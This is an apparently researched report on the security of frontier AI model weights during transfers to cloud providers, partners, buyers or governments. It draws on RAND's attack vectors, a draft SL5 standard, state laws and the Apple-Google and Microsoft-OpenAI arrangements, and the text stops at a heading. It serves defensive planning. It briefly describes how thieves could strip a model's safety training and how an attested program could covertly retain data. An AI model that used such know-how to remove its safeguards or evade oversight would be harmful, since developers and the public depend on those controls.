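# Security risks when custody of frontier model weights changes hands

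## What model weights are and what changes when their custody moves

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. Together with the code that runs them, they make up the model. Current models are networks of simple computing units, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight as the strength of one connection between such units. During training, developers run huge amounts of text, images or other data through the network and adjust those strengths when it makes mistakes. *California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on the most capable ("frontier") models, defines a model weight similarly, as any numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

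Many frontier developers keep their weights private and sell access to their models' outputs, but the weights do not always stay with the company that made them. A developer may run its model on a cloud provider's machines, give a copy of the weights to a commercial partner or a government, or be acquired. Each time, someone new gains practical control over the weights, and the previous holder should give up that control or share it on agreed terms. The risks arise because weights are computer files, which people can copy, alter and delete like any others.

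Model weights are unusually valuable files. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, argues that they concentrate the computing power, data and research that went into training. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Whoever obtains a copy skips that expense and pays only to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in service, concludes that a competitor with the weights could offer the same model at negligible extra cost.

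### What has to travel with the weights

Weights do nothing until a program loads them, arranges them in the right layers and combines them with the user's input. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a large model, in July 2026. A user's copy on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, has 118 files, 96 of which contain the weights. The others include several short programs and a 7-kilobyte configuration file, which records the architecture, meaning the layout of the network before any training. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) takes its account of K3's 93 layers, 69 of one type and 24 of another, from this file.

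Running the model for users also takes software, called serving code. One such program is vLLM, and the instructions in its *Kimi K3* call for a special build and a recent chip driver. The listed set-ups spread the model over eight or sixteen chips.

These requirements delay a thief more than they prevent theft. RAND names only computing power and the architecture as things a thief needs besides the weights. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because it is small and many engineers have to know it, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights. In an authorised transfer, the sender supplies everything, so someone who steals from the recipient can find a complete working package with instructions.

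If the developer has encrypted the weights, the recipient also needs the decryption key, which is a few dozen bytes long. Without the key, a company cannot run the model even if it holds terabytes of encrypted weights.

A transfer of weights may not include the system around the model. Bengio and colleagues classify GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and content processing. Much of what limits misuse of a commercial model is part of the system. Filters block harmful questions and answers, and the company monitors use and can check and close accounts. None of these safeguards are in the weight files, so a new custodian has to obtain them separately or build its own.

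The model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests moves with the weights, because training put it there, but it can be removed. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a task force on protecting AI data centres, warned that thieves could strip out safety training. Bengio and colleagues describe the same weakness in models whose weights anyone can download. A lawful buyer or partner has the same technical ability, restrained only by its motives and its contract.

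### How large the files are

The size of a weight file is roughly the number of parameters times the space that each one takes. Take a model with one trillion parameters at two bytes (16 bits) each:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes, or 2 terabytes.

A two-terabyte file of model weights fits on a portable drive. At eight bits per byte, the file contains 16 trillion bits. Sending it over a link that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. A link ten times faster takes less than three minutes. Real transfers are somewhat slower because no link devotes its full capacity to the file.

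The example is realistic, since *JFinBench* (2026), a test of models on Japanese financial examinations, counts Kimi K2.6, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Mistral Large 4 as trillion-parameter models. The two-byte rule also fits the figures in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which lists a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba at about 61 gigabytes in a 16-bit format and 31 gigabytes in an 8-bit one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but Moonshot stores most of them at about four bits each, so the whole package is 1.56 terabytes and would cross the same link in 21 minutes. Developers of closed models rarely publish such figures, although RAND cites an outside estimate that puts GPT-4's weights in the terabytes.

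RAND argues that the size of model weights helps the defender, because unauthorised copying of large files is easier to notice or prevent. This is true when the outbound connection is slow. At 10 megabits per second, a thousandth of the speed in the example, 2 terabytes would take more than 18 days to transfer. But a planned transfer requires somebody to open a fast connection out of the building and to expect a very large flow of data over it, so size protects the weights least during the transfer itself.

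### Custody, ownership, licence and access

Custody means practical power over a usable copy of the weights, whoever owns them. It begins when a person can make or run a copy without asking permission. A custodian is a person or organisation that has this power and is responsible for it. Ownership is a legal title, and a licence is the owner's permission to use the weights under certain conditions. Access through an interface is weaker than any of these, because the customer only sends requests and receives answers while the model runs on someone else's servers. Some developers let customers adjust a model this way, but the customer still never holds the file.

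It can be hard to say who has custody of a model's weights, as when a developer runs its own model in a rented data centre. The cloud provider has no title to the weights and perhaps no right to look at them, but it controls the building, the machines and the software underneath the developer's own. If the weights sit unencrypted in the memory of an ordinary server, the provider's administrators may be able to read them, and provider and developer then both have custody. Confidential computing, which processes data inside hardware meant to keep it hidden from the machine's operator, could take most of that power away from the provider if it works as intended, although the provider could still switch the machines off.

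When a partner holds a licensed copy of a model's weights on its own servers, the developer still owns the weights, but the partner has full custody of that copy. The licence may forbid the partner to retrain the model, share it with others or keep it beyond a certain date, but it does not physically prevent the partner from doing these things. The licence's expiry changes the partner's legal position but does not remove the files from its disks.

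A merger can transfer custody of model weights without moving any files, so a log of file transfers would not show the change. The weights stay on the same servers under the same keys, but the new owner now has authority over the staff who manage them. Only a few people at a developer usually have, or should have, control over the weights. RAND points out that most uses do not require the ability to read the full weights, so staff can work through interfaces that resist copying. The buyer can quickly change who has control, appoint new administrators and connect the company's network to its own.

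A merger transfers know-how as well as weights. A company can, in principle, locate and count the weights, but no inventory of files will capture the know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts weights with this know-how, which generally has no single digital form and is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. An engineer who leaves after the merger takes some of it along.

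Legal ownership can also change without a change in custody. A buyer may own a model from signing but still depend on the seller's servers to run it for weeks afterward.

### Transfer as copying

Moving model weights from one machine to another means copying them. A computer reads the bytes at the source, writes the same bytes at the destination, and deletes the original only if instructed to. Shipping a disk makes little difference, since someone must first copy the weights onto it. The recipient can test the new copy within hours, but the deletion takes place on equipment the recipient does not control. The recipient therefore has to rely on the sender's promise to delete the original, and proving that the sender did so is much harder than checking the copy.

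Model weights usually exist in more than one copy. Every group of machines that answers requests holds one. Engineers also make backups, keep earlier versions and set up temporary storage for the transfer. In May 2025 Thiergart said that some researchers at AI companies still had weights on their laptops, though she expected this to become less common. A retained copy is any copy that the old custodian or an intermediary still has after the transfer.

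The handover takes longer than the 27 minutes of copying because it runs from the first preparation for a transfer until the old custodian's access and copies are gone. If a forgotten backup survives, the handover never fully ends. During this period, engineers from both organisations, and often contractors, have some access to the same files. This increases the number of possible insiders, meaning people who misuse access that they legitimately hold. One common precaution is two-person control, a rule that no one can perform a sensitive act alone. Another is a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held an asset, when, and in what condition. Such a record works well for a sealed box, but for weights it covers only the copies that somebody wrote down.

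Model weights cannot be recalled once copies have spread. Bengio and colleagues note that when a developer publishes weights, a hosting site can later remove its page but cannot delete the copies people have already stored elsewhere. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 26 July 2026, and the user's copy was on Hugging Face by the next day. If a single retained copy of a private model leaked, its weights could not be recalled either, even though the developer had not chosen to release them.

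### Three harms, and the tools against them

Disclosure means someone who should not have a usable copy gets one. Undetected alteration means the weights in use differ from those the developer approved, and nobody has noticed. The cause may be a disk error, a faulty conversion or a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger. Loss of availability means the rightful holder can no longer run the model, because the files are gone, a key is missing or another party has shut the machines down.

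RAND's 2024 study focuses on disclosure. It mentions the integrity and availability of a model as important but leaves both outside its scope. Thiergart treats sabotage as a separate threat and expects the temptation to sabotage to grow when rival countries' models are about equally good. California requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer", which covers alteration as well as disclosure.

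The three harms call for precautions that conflict. Every spare copy guards against loss but is also one more copy to steal. A seller who deletes the weights before the buyer has tested them may destroy the model, but waiting leaves two complete sets in existence. When a trade-off is unavoidable, it matters that a clean backup can repair a loss, or an alteration once somebody finds it, but not a disclosure.

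Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects weights stored on a disk or being sent between two sites, but ordinary chips compute on unscrambled numbers, so the protection lapses when the model runs.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file changes. The recipient computes the hash and compares it with the sender's value. A match shows that the file arrived intact, though it may already have been flawed when it was sent. Searching for retained copies by hash would miss one converted from 16 bits to 8, because the converted copy has a different hash even though it still works. The recipient also needs to know that the sender's value is genuine, which a digital signature can establish. The sender creates the signature from the file or its hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check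 who signed and whether anything has changed since.

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them internally, so an operator can request a decryption or a signature without seeing the key. Attestation is signed proof from hardware of what it is and which software it is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) lists protecting machine-learning models as one use of attestation. The owner releases the model, or the key to it, only after the remote machine passes the check.

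Hardware for protecting keys is an established product, but protection for terabytes of weights in use is much less settled. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what the field most needed. Confidential computing for weights and other key components ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for the weights ranked eighth.

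### Four kinds of transfer

The recipient may be a cloud provider, a commercial partner, a buyer or a government. A cloud arrangement adds a custodian and normally leaves the developer with its own copies. A partnership does the same, but the partner runs the model for its own products and may need the filters and monitoring tools as well as the weights. In both cases, custody changes again when the contract ends and the recipient should delete its copy. This step is easier to neglect than the first transfer because nobody is waiting for a delivery.

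After an acquisition, the buyer should be the only custodian, apart from any suppliers it keeps. Copies may remain with the seller's remaining businesses, its former staff and the companies that used to host its files. A government may want weights to test or use a model, sometimes on closed networks that the developer cannot inspect. In that case, the developer has to rely on the government's account of where the copies are.

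## What threat models, security standards and laws say about transfers

Most published advice on protecting model weights concerns weights that stay where they are. Its vocabulary comes largely from a 2024 RAND study, and a 2026 draft standard adds detail to the top of RAND's scale of security levels. Three US states and the European Union have also added legal duties. Very little of this material deals directly with a change of custodian, so anyone who argues that handovers are dangerous has to rely mostly on sources about other situations.

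### RAND's attackers, attacks and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people: six national security officials specialising in information security, six security experts from industry, 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two insider-threat specialists. With their help, the researchers sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", from hobbyists (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5).

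They then listed ways to steal weights. They included an attack if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that had never become public. The list has 38 attack vectors in nine categories, ranging from unpatched software to the military seizure of a data centre.

The experts rated how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker on a scale from 1 to 5, assuming that the victim was an average technology company with basic security. The scores are rough summaries of opinion. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weak attackers, but their views varied widely on eavesdropping, physical intrusion, supply chains and the recruitment of insiders. They did generally accept that insiders are a significant source of risk.

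Finally, RAND defined a security level to match each class of attacker and listed the minimum measures for it. Some of those measures bear on moving weights:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that bear on movement |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Sensitive data stay inside the organisation; access leaves a log |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights travel only over encrypted, non-public channels; staff track copies across the network |
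| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central stores hold the weights; several people authorise sensitive actions |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits how fast data can leave; the company vets its investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network stores the weights; everyone works under supervision |

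RAND offers these lists as a starting point for security teams and says they are not a compliance regime. In 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach. Experts also agreed less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

Each RAND security level describes how well one organisation guards its own systems, but a transfer involves two organisations and a route between them. If a developer at SL3 gives a copy of its weights to a partner at SL2, that copy has SL2 protection, however well the developer protects its own. At SL3, RAND calls for supply-chain security to match the organisation's own. It also lists "on-premises deployment", where a separate organisation runs the model independently, among five settings in which weights need protection.

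### Attacks that a handover makes easier

None of the 38 vectors is specifically an attack on a transfer, but a handover makes several of them easier. The clearest example is "additional (less secure) copies", RAND's term for backups or temporary files that the security team has neglected or never knew about. A transfer produces both. RAND's examples involve data other than model weights. In one, a thief stole a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop, which held personal records of 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel.

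Configuration errors are a similar risk, since a transfer requires engineers to open access that is normally closed. In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, 19 times the size of the two-terabyte model in the earlier example, because an access token gave more permission than anyone intended. The data included backups of employees' workstations.

A handover may also bring in outside firms, such as migration specialists, hosting companies and lawyers, which adds to the number of people who may have access. Hackers entered the US Office of Personnel Management with a credential stolen from a subcontractor. RAND's experts were particularly worried about "break glass" access, which is emergency or administrative rights that bypass the normal controls. Legal departments, which are busy during a deal, sometimes have such rights.

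An eavesdropper on the link between two sites could capture the weights. If the sender has encrypted them, the attacker also needs the key. Many experts thought side channels, such as a machine's power use or radio emissions, were too slow to leak full weights. A key is much smaller, so it is a more practical target for a side-channel attack.

In two of RAND's attack vectors, the handover itself could be the attack. In the first, "organizational leverage", an investor with hidden aims promotes a collaboration that gives another institution legitimate access. In the second, some or all of the company's leaders knowingly grant access, perhaps for payment. Two-person control and access logs would not catch either attack, because people with the authority to approve each step would have done so.

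The evidence is stronger for some of these vectors than for others. RAND's experts mostly agreed about the category that includes stray copies and configuration errors, and the study gives many documented examples of both. Their opinions varied most on the categories that include eavesdropping, compromised vendors and organisational leverage.

### What the SL5 draft requires when weights move

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned RAND's top security level into draft requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote version 0.1 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, years to work and up to $1 billion. The draft is far from complete because it concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

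The draft centres on the weight enclave, a closed-off network containing the most sensitive models and every system that needs direct access to them. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and enclaves at different sites may not connect directly. Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave, so that stealing the weights would take impractically long even if nobody noticed the attempt. Each organisation sets its own cap. A cap of about half a megabit per second would stretch the theft of a two-terabyte file over a year (16 trillion bits divided by 31.5 million seconds).

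The same cap would apply to an authorised transfer, so the draft requires any transfer above the limit to go on encrypted physical media, with suitable physical safeguards. In practice somebody carries disks out of the building, and the cap, which is the strongest automatic defence against theft, does not protect them. A thief who took the disks would still need the key, which is a good reason to send it separately.

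The draft also requires two authorised people to approve an operation on the weights, and at least one of them must be a custodian from the highest of five vetting tiers. It suggests enforcing this technically, for example by splitting a secret so that neither person can act alone. Two people with top-tier clearance must also be present at all times in the areas where the protected systems run. Anyone without that clearance, including a vendor's technician, needs a continuous escort. If both parties to a handover followed these rules, each would have to escort the other's engineers in these areas.

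Thiergart and colleagues allow ordinary sites in an SL5 network to communicate through two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. But they are unsure whether any long-distance connection can withstand an attack by a capable state, even with several such devices. If none can, disks will remain the only route for large transfers, and training one model across distant sites may become impossible. RAND's SL2, by contrast, requires only an encrypted, non-public channel.

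The draft has no procedure for giving weights to another organisation. It builds on the US government's catalogue of security controls and repeats the catalogue's remark that transfers between organisations may require an agreement on how to enforce the flow of information, but it does not explain how this would apply to weights. Both people who approve an operation could work for the sender. The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its building, and lists the value of such self-certification as another open question. A developer would have reason to question that value before sending weights to such a building.

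### The case for keeping weights inside hardware

In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues proposed a more radical approach, a tamper-resistant "secure weight module" that would store the weights and do all the model's computation inside one sealed boundary. Requests and answers would pass through a very limited interface. The chip would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions that an intruder could use to copy data. Existing confidential computing, by contrast, depends on dozens of components, and an attacker who compromises any one of them may reach the weights.

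Before loading the weights onto such a module, the sender could use attestation to check that it was genuine and correctly configured. The recipient could then run the model without having a file to copy. If the modules worked and no copies of the weights remained outside them, counting the modules would be enough to count the copies, and a chain of custody would be nearly as useful for weights as it is for a sealed box. The paper also describes a role for modules in international agreements, where each side wants proof of how the other is using a model.

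The full device is probably several years from production. Gekker and colleagues report estimates that tamper resistance against states would alone take 18 months to four years, and they want the finished device to reduce performance by less than about 10%. The device would not stop a customer from collecting a model's answers and training an imitation on them. It also raises the question of who controls the keys, since a recipient may possess the device while another party decides whether it runs. Some of the authors work for a company that sells security testing and audits. The paper discloses this interest and names recommendations that benefit the company, but the device is not among them.

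### Five reasons to expect more risk, and their weak points

These sources together support an argument that handovers raise the risk of theft. It has five premises, and each is open to challenge.

Handing over model weights creates copies of them. RAND considers it critical to concentrate copies in a few monitored systems, because many other controls depend on that, and it warns that one neglected copy can defeat an otherwise thorough defence. Encrypted copies are less dangerous, because a thief can't use them without the key. A transfer may also prompt the first proper search for old copies in years, which could leave the organisations with fewer copies than before, but only if someone is assigned to search.

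A transfer gives more people access to the weights, and RAND's experts disagreed about how much this matters. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of authorised people falls drastically, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND proposes that most staff work through copy-resistant interfaces, which is a good solution for the months after a handover. During the move, however, someone has to read and write the complete files, which those interfaces are designed to prevent.

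The third premise, that the weaker party's security determines the risk, is the most contestable. It holds while both parties have a copy, because a thief can choose the easier target. But the receiver may be the more secure of the two. RAND notes that organisations gain a variety of protections simply by using modern platforms and cloud providers, and a small developer's weights may be safer in a large provider's data centre than on the developer's own servers. In that case the handover adds risk temporarily but leaves the weights safer afterwards, provided that the old custodian deletes its copies.

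Automated monitoring is also less reliable during a migration. It detects theft partly by noticing unusual behaviour, such as new accounts, large outbound data flows or work at odd hours, all of which are normal during a migration. If the sender specifies in advance which files will move, by which route and when, any other large flow becomes more suspicious than usual. This works for the main copy, but less well for the surrounding changes to accounts, software and staff, which nobody can list as exactly.

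Outsiders may know roughly when custody will change, because companies announce acquisitions and contracts expire on schedule. An attacker can therefore plan ahead. Deadlines can also lead people to cut corners. RAND describes attackers who could disrupt an important service in the hope that staff, hurrying to repair it, will connect outside devices to an isolated system. But the parties can copy the weights on a different date from the deal and keep that date secret. The defender also knows when to add guards. Timing may matter little to the most capable intruders, because most of them, according to RAND, stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them.

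### A sum with two custodians

Suppose one custodian has a 2% chance each year of losing the weights to a thief, and another has a 5% chance. If both have a copy and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy leaks within the year is:

1 − (0.98 × 0.95) = 1 − 0.931 = 0.069, or 6.9%.

This is worse than either custodian alone, so "the weaker party's security governs" slightly understates the problem.

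Thefts from the two custodians may not be independent, because the custodians may share a cloud provider, a contractor or flawed software. That alone makes little difference to the total, which would be 5% if every theft from the safer custodian coincided with one from the other, and 7% if the two never happened in the same year.

The handover may also raise the 2% and the 5% themselves, which is more worrying. Connecting two networks gives an intruder in one a path into the other, and news of the transfer may attract attackers to both. If each custodian's risk doubled for a year, the total would be 13.6%.

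The same method shows how a transfer can reduce risk. Suppose the sender is the custodian with the 5% annual risk, and it deletes all its copies after three months. Its risk for that quarter is about 1.3%, which combines with the receiver's 2% for the full year to give about 3.2%. That is less than the 5% the sender would have faced by keeping the weights. From the second year on, the risk is 2% a year. The first year's reduction disappears if the move itself adds a risk of more than about 1.8%. If the sender secretly or carelessly keeps a copy, the total stays at 6.9% every year.

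The percentages are invented, and too few incidents are public to estimate real ones. In 2024 RAND counted one leak of a leading model, or arguably two, and its national security experts said most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### What the laws require for weights

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. Illinois adopted a similar law in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely following the definitions, thresholds and structure of SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, so the duties are broadly the same in all three states. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires a developer's published framework to cover protection against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The act takes effect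 on 1 January 2027, but the framework duty begins a year later, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

These clauses cover unauthorised transfers and do not set out how a developer should carry out a transfer it has agreed to. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier, engrossed version of the bill, defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model, or starts its training, using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework duty applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A partner that receives finished weights and only runs them does not fit the definition. Neither does a government, because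 "person" covers only nongovernmental bodies.

The reporting rule in the same version has a similar gap. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a contractor copied a model during a handover and no one had yet been killed or injured, the rule would not require the developer to report the theft.

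A developer can narrow these gaps by writing a handover procedure into its own framework. The engrossed bill does not require such a procedure, but would make it enforceable once included. A developer that fails to comply with its framework can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Companies may sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories undertake to account for every stored copy of unreleased weights and to encrypt the weights in storage and in transport. They must keep protecting the weights until they publish or securely delete them, so a signatory that sold a model but kept a backup would still have to protect the backup. The code has no separate procedure for a change of custodian, and it does not bind a recipient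 that has not signed it.

The engrossed Illinois bill comes closest to addressing a change of custody. It requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency and to renew it every year, or sooner if ownership of a frontier model is transferred or the reported information materially changes. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. The state would know who had bought a model, but the bill does not require the statement to cover where the weights are or whether the seller has deleted its copies. A developer that gave a partner a complete copy but kept the title would not have to renew early on the ground of a transfer, because ownership would not have changed.

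## Weights run by cloud providers and commercial partners

Cloud companies and commercial partners already run some of the most valuable AI models, under contracts that are mostly not public. The public evidence is mostly announcements in which companies tend to reassure users about their data but say little about weights. The best documented arrangement is between Apple and Google.

### Who holds what in Apple's arrangement with Google

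Private Cloud Compute is Apple's system for handling AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. It launched in 2024 on Apple-built servers in data centres that Apple controlled. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced in a joint statement (Google, 2026) that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. In June Apple extended the system to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the Google machines handle the hardest tasks, such as complex reasoning.

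Google provides the servers, which contain Nvidia and Intel processors and Google's own Titan security chip. Apple controls the software that handles requests, and Apple devices trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved. The two companies jointly wrote the open-source code beneath that software, which runs the physical machine, according to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*.

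It is less clear who has the weights. NVIDIA describes the models as custom-built by Apple and Google, so Google's engineers may have had copies before any server went live. In March 2026 The Information reported, citing one unnamed person, that Apple had "complete access" to Gemini in its own data centres and could use it to make smaller models. That could mean Apple has a copy of Gemini's weights or only broad access through an interface. MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (2026) describes Apple collecting Gemini's answers and reasoning to train the smaller models, which does not require the weights. If Apple does have Gemini's weights, each company holds weights that belong to the other.

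### How servers are admitted and recorded

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes how the company checks and certifies its own servers. At the factory, staff list each server's components and photograph them at high resolution, then seal the machine and activate a tamper switch. Several Apple teams check the server again when it reaches the data centre, comparing records from independent sources while an outside observer monitors the process. The server then receives a certificate for keys held in its security chip. A user's device will not send data to a server whose certificate it cannot validate.

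Outside auditors examine this admission process but give no opinion on Apple's AI services themselves. The latest report Apple listed in July 2026 covers the year to 30 April, before the Google expansion.

For the Google machines, Apple keeps a ledger of all the hardware in the fleet. It can add entries but cannot secretly change old ones. Any component that could leak user data if compromised must also pass software checks rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors. If an attacker forged one vendor's attestation, the other vendor's check should still fail. Apple's announcement does not mention factory photographs, tamper switches or an outside observer for these machines. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a preview over the summer.

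The ledger records the chain of custody for servers. It could help show which machines were authorized to run a model, but not how many copies of the weights exist elsewhere.

### What Google cannot see

Apple designed the system so that the company running a server cannot read what users send to it. A user's device checks the server's attestation against a public log of approved software, then encrypts the request with a key that only approved servers can use. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address, and the equipment that directs traffic cannot decrypt the request. The server decrypts the request, answers it and deletes the user's data. Administrators have no remote shell, the usual tool for logging in to a server and inspecting it.

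Apple says the same core requirements apply on Google's machines. If the system works as described, Google's staff cannot read requests or answers even though Google runs the building. But these promises cover user data, and the announcement does not mention weights.

The *Confidential Inference Paper*, which Anthropic hosts on its website, distinguishes the data owner, who sends the request, from the model owner and the service provider. The distinction matters because a server needs each request only briefly but must keep the weights available for the next one. Deleting everything after each answer would protect the user, but it would also remove the weights the server needs to keep running the model.

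Apple also limits the damage from a compromised server by preventing anyone from steering a particular user's requests to it. If requests are spread evenly, an attacker who controls one server in a thousand sees about 0.1% of them. But if that server has a complete copy of the model, the attacker may get all the weights. If a large model is split across several servers, the attacker needs to control all of them, but they are still a tiny part of the fleet.

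The weights probably benefit from some of the protections designed for users. Confidential computing should hide both the weights and users' requests in a server's memory, and an administrator without a shell has fewer ways to copy files. Apple's 2024 design also gives "model assets" the same integrity protection as the operating system, which guards against alteration but does not prevent reading. The public documents do not identify who has the keys to the stored weights or describe how the weights reach Google's servers. If Google kept a copy from the joint development work, these protections would stop a dishonest technician but not Google itself.

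*Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes an option already available to Google's cloud customers, in which Intel independently verifies a machine before a program receives its decryption keys. A developer could use it to protect encrypted weights without relying on Google to verify its own machine. Apple's announcement does not say whether Apple protects its weights this way.

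### What attestation and inspection leave out

Attestation identifies the software on a server, but someone still has to establish what that software does. In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) built a small imitation of Apple's system for processing photographs. Two versions of a program passed the same checks and returned identical images for 27 photographs. One version also kept about 48 kilobytes of data, from which the researchers could almost perfectly reconstruct the 64-by-64-pixel image it had analysed.

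The experiment did not involve Apple's real servers, and the researchers had put both programs on the approved list themselves. It therefore shows what an approved program could do, but is not evidence that Apple does it. Attestation would likewise not expose an approved program that secretly copied model weights. However, sending terabytes out of a data centre is harder to hide than keeping 48 kilobytes, so limits on outgoing data would protect weights better than photographs.

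Apple publishes the software for outside researchers to inspect, which is an advantage over most cloud services. But *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) found that Apple releases only part of the source code, and that researchers cannot rebuild the finished programs from it to check that the two match. It also found that the live service departed from the published code by skipping a signature check on one kind of access token, although code for that check existed. The tests were done on Apple's own servers before the expansion and did not expose any weights.

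A government might also order Google to hand over what is on its machines. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, asking what happens if Google has to comply with a request that Apple would have fought. The servers delete user data, so there should be little of it to hand over, but the weights remain, and the outcome of such an order for them depends on who has the keys. InfoQ reports that the companies have not disclosed which of Google's regions they use, so outsiders cannot tell which governments could make such a demand.

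### Microsoft, OpenAI and models on several clouds

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models and also has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products. Under the terms announced in April 2026 in OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*, the licence runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, but OpenAI can now offer all its products through any cloud provider.

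The published clause does not specify where Microsoft keeps any weights or which employees can read them, and it leaves unclear whether Microsoft would have to delete its copies after 2032. Microsoft's roles as host and licensee carry different risks. If Microsoft only hosts a model, OpenAI could in principle keep the decryption keys and limit what Microsoft's staff can access, but a licensee that runs or adapts the model for its own products needs a usable copy.

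OpenAI began using other clouds before the new terms. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in summer 2025 to run services on Google's cloud. In February 2026 Amazon became the exclusive outside cloud distributor of OpenAI Frontier, a platform for managing AI agents. OpenAI also planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Anthropic's Claude models are also available through several clouds, including Amazon's.

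These announcements do not show how each cloud stores the weights. A developer may rent machines and run the model itself, or the cloud company may run the model as a service. In the second arrangement, the provider's engineers usually work more with the serving software, and possibly with the weights. A model may also need to be converted for a different kind of chip, and an inventory then has to list the hash of each version.

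Spreading a model over several clouds protects its availability, because the developer can keep serving customers if one provider fails or ends the contract. It also raises the risk of theft. For example, if three hosts each had an independent 2% annual risk of theft (an invented figure), the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 1 − (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98), or about 5.9%.

Amazon's planned investment is also relevant to RAND's warning about investors who use their influence to gain access to weights. Nothing suggests that Amazon has done this, and a large investor has reasons to protect its investment. But an investor that also hosts the model has both commercial influence and physical control of the machines, so the developer should not let the same executives negotiate the deal and approve access to the weights.

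### The dispute over insiders at Anthropic's cloud providers

A public argument about Anthropic's security commitments concerned whether a cloud provider's staff count as outsiders or insiders. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections for its more capable models, was meant to stop most attackers from stealing weights but excluded "sophisticated insiders". A critic objected that the exclusion seemed to include people at partner companies with authorised access to the weights, some of whom might be senior executives whose interests conflict with Anthropic's. The critic estimated that hundreds of people had the opportunity and a motive, but conceded that the number might be in the tens, since Anthropic had not disclosed whom it regarded as authorised.

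A person replying on Anthropic's side said that the standard does cover partners' employees who can physically reach the machines but are not authorised to access the weights. That person believed Anthropic was highly protected against these employees, but did not know every detail of how it had vetted its partners' controls. Anthropic might still treat a theft by an insider the standard excludes as a security incident.

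This settled part of the question of scope but not whether the protection was adequate. If most data-centre managers and cloud executives are not authorised to access the weights, the standard covers them, and Anthropic has to be able to stop the people who run the buildings, which the critic doubted it could do. If they are authorised, the standard may exclude them and so cover less than a reader would expect. Neither side offered public evidence of what a particular executive or technician could do.

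The critic did accept that permission to use weights on an approved machine need not include permission to copy them to another machine or to work without detailed logs. A developer could make such a policy clearer by writing those limits into its contracts and treating any breach as theft, whoever committed it.

### Interface access compared with holding a copy

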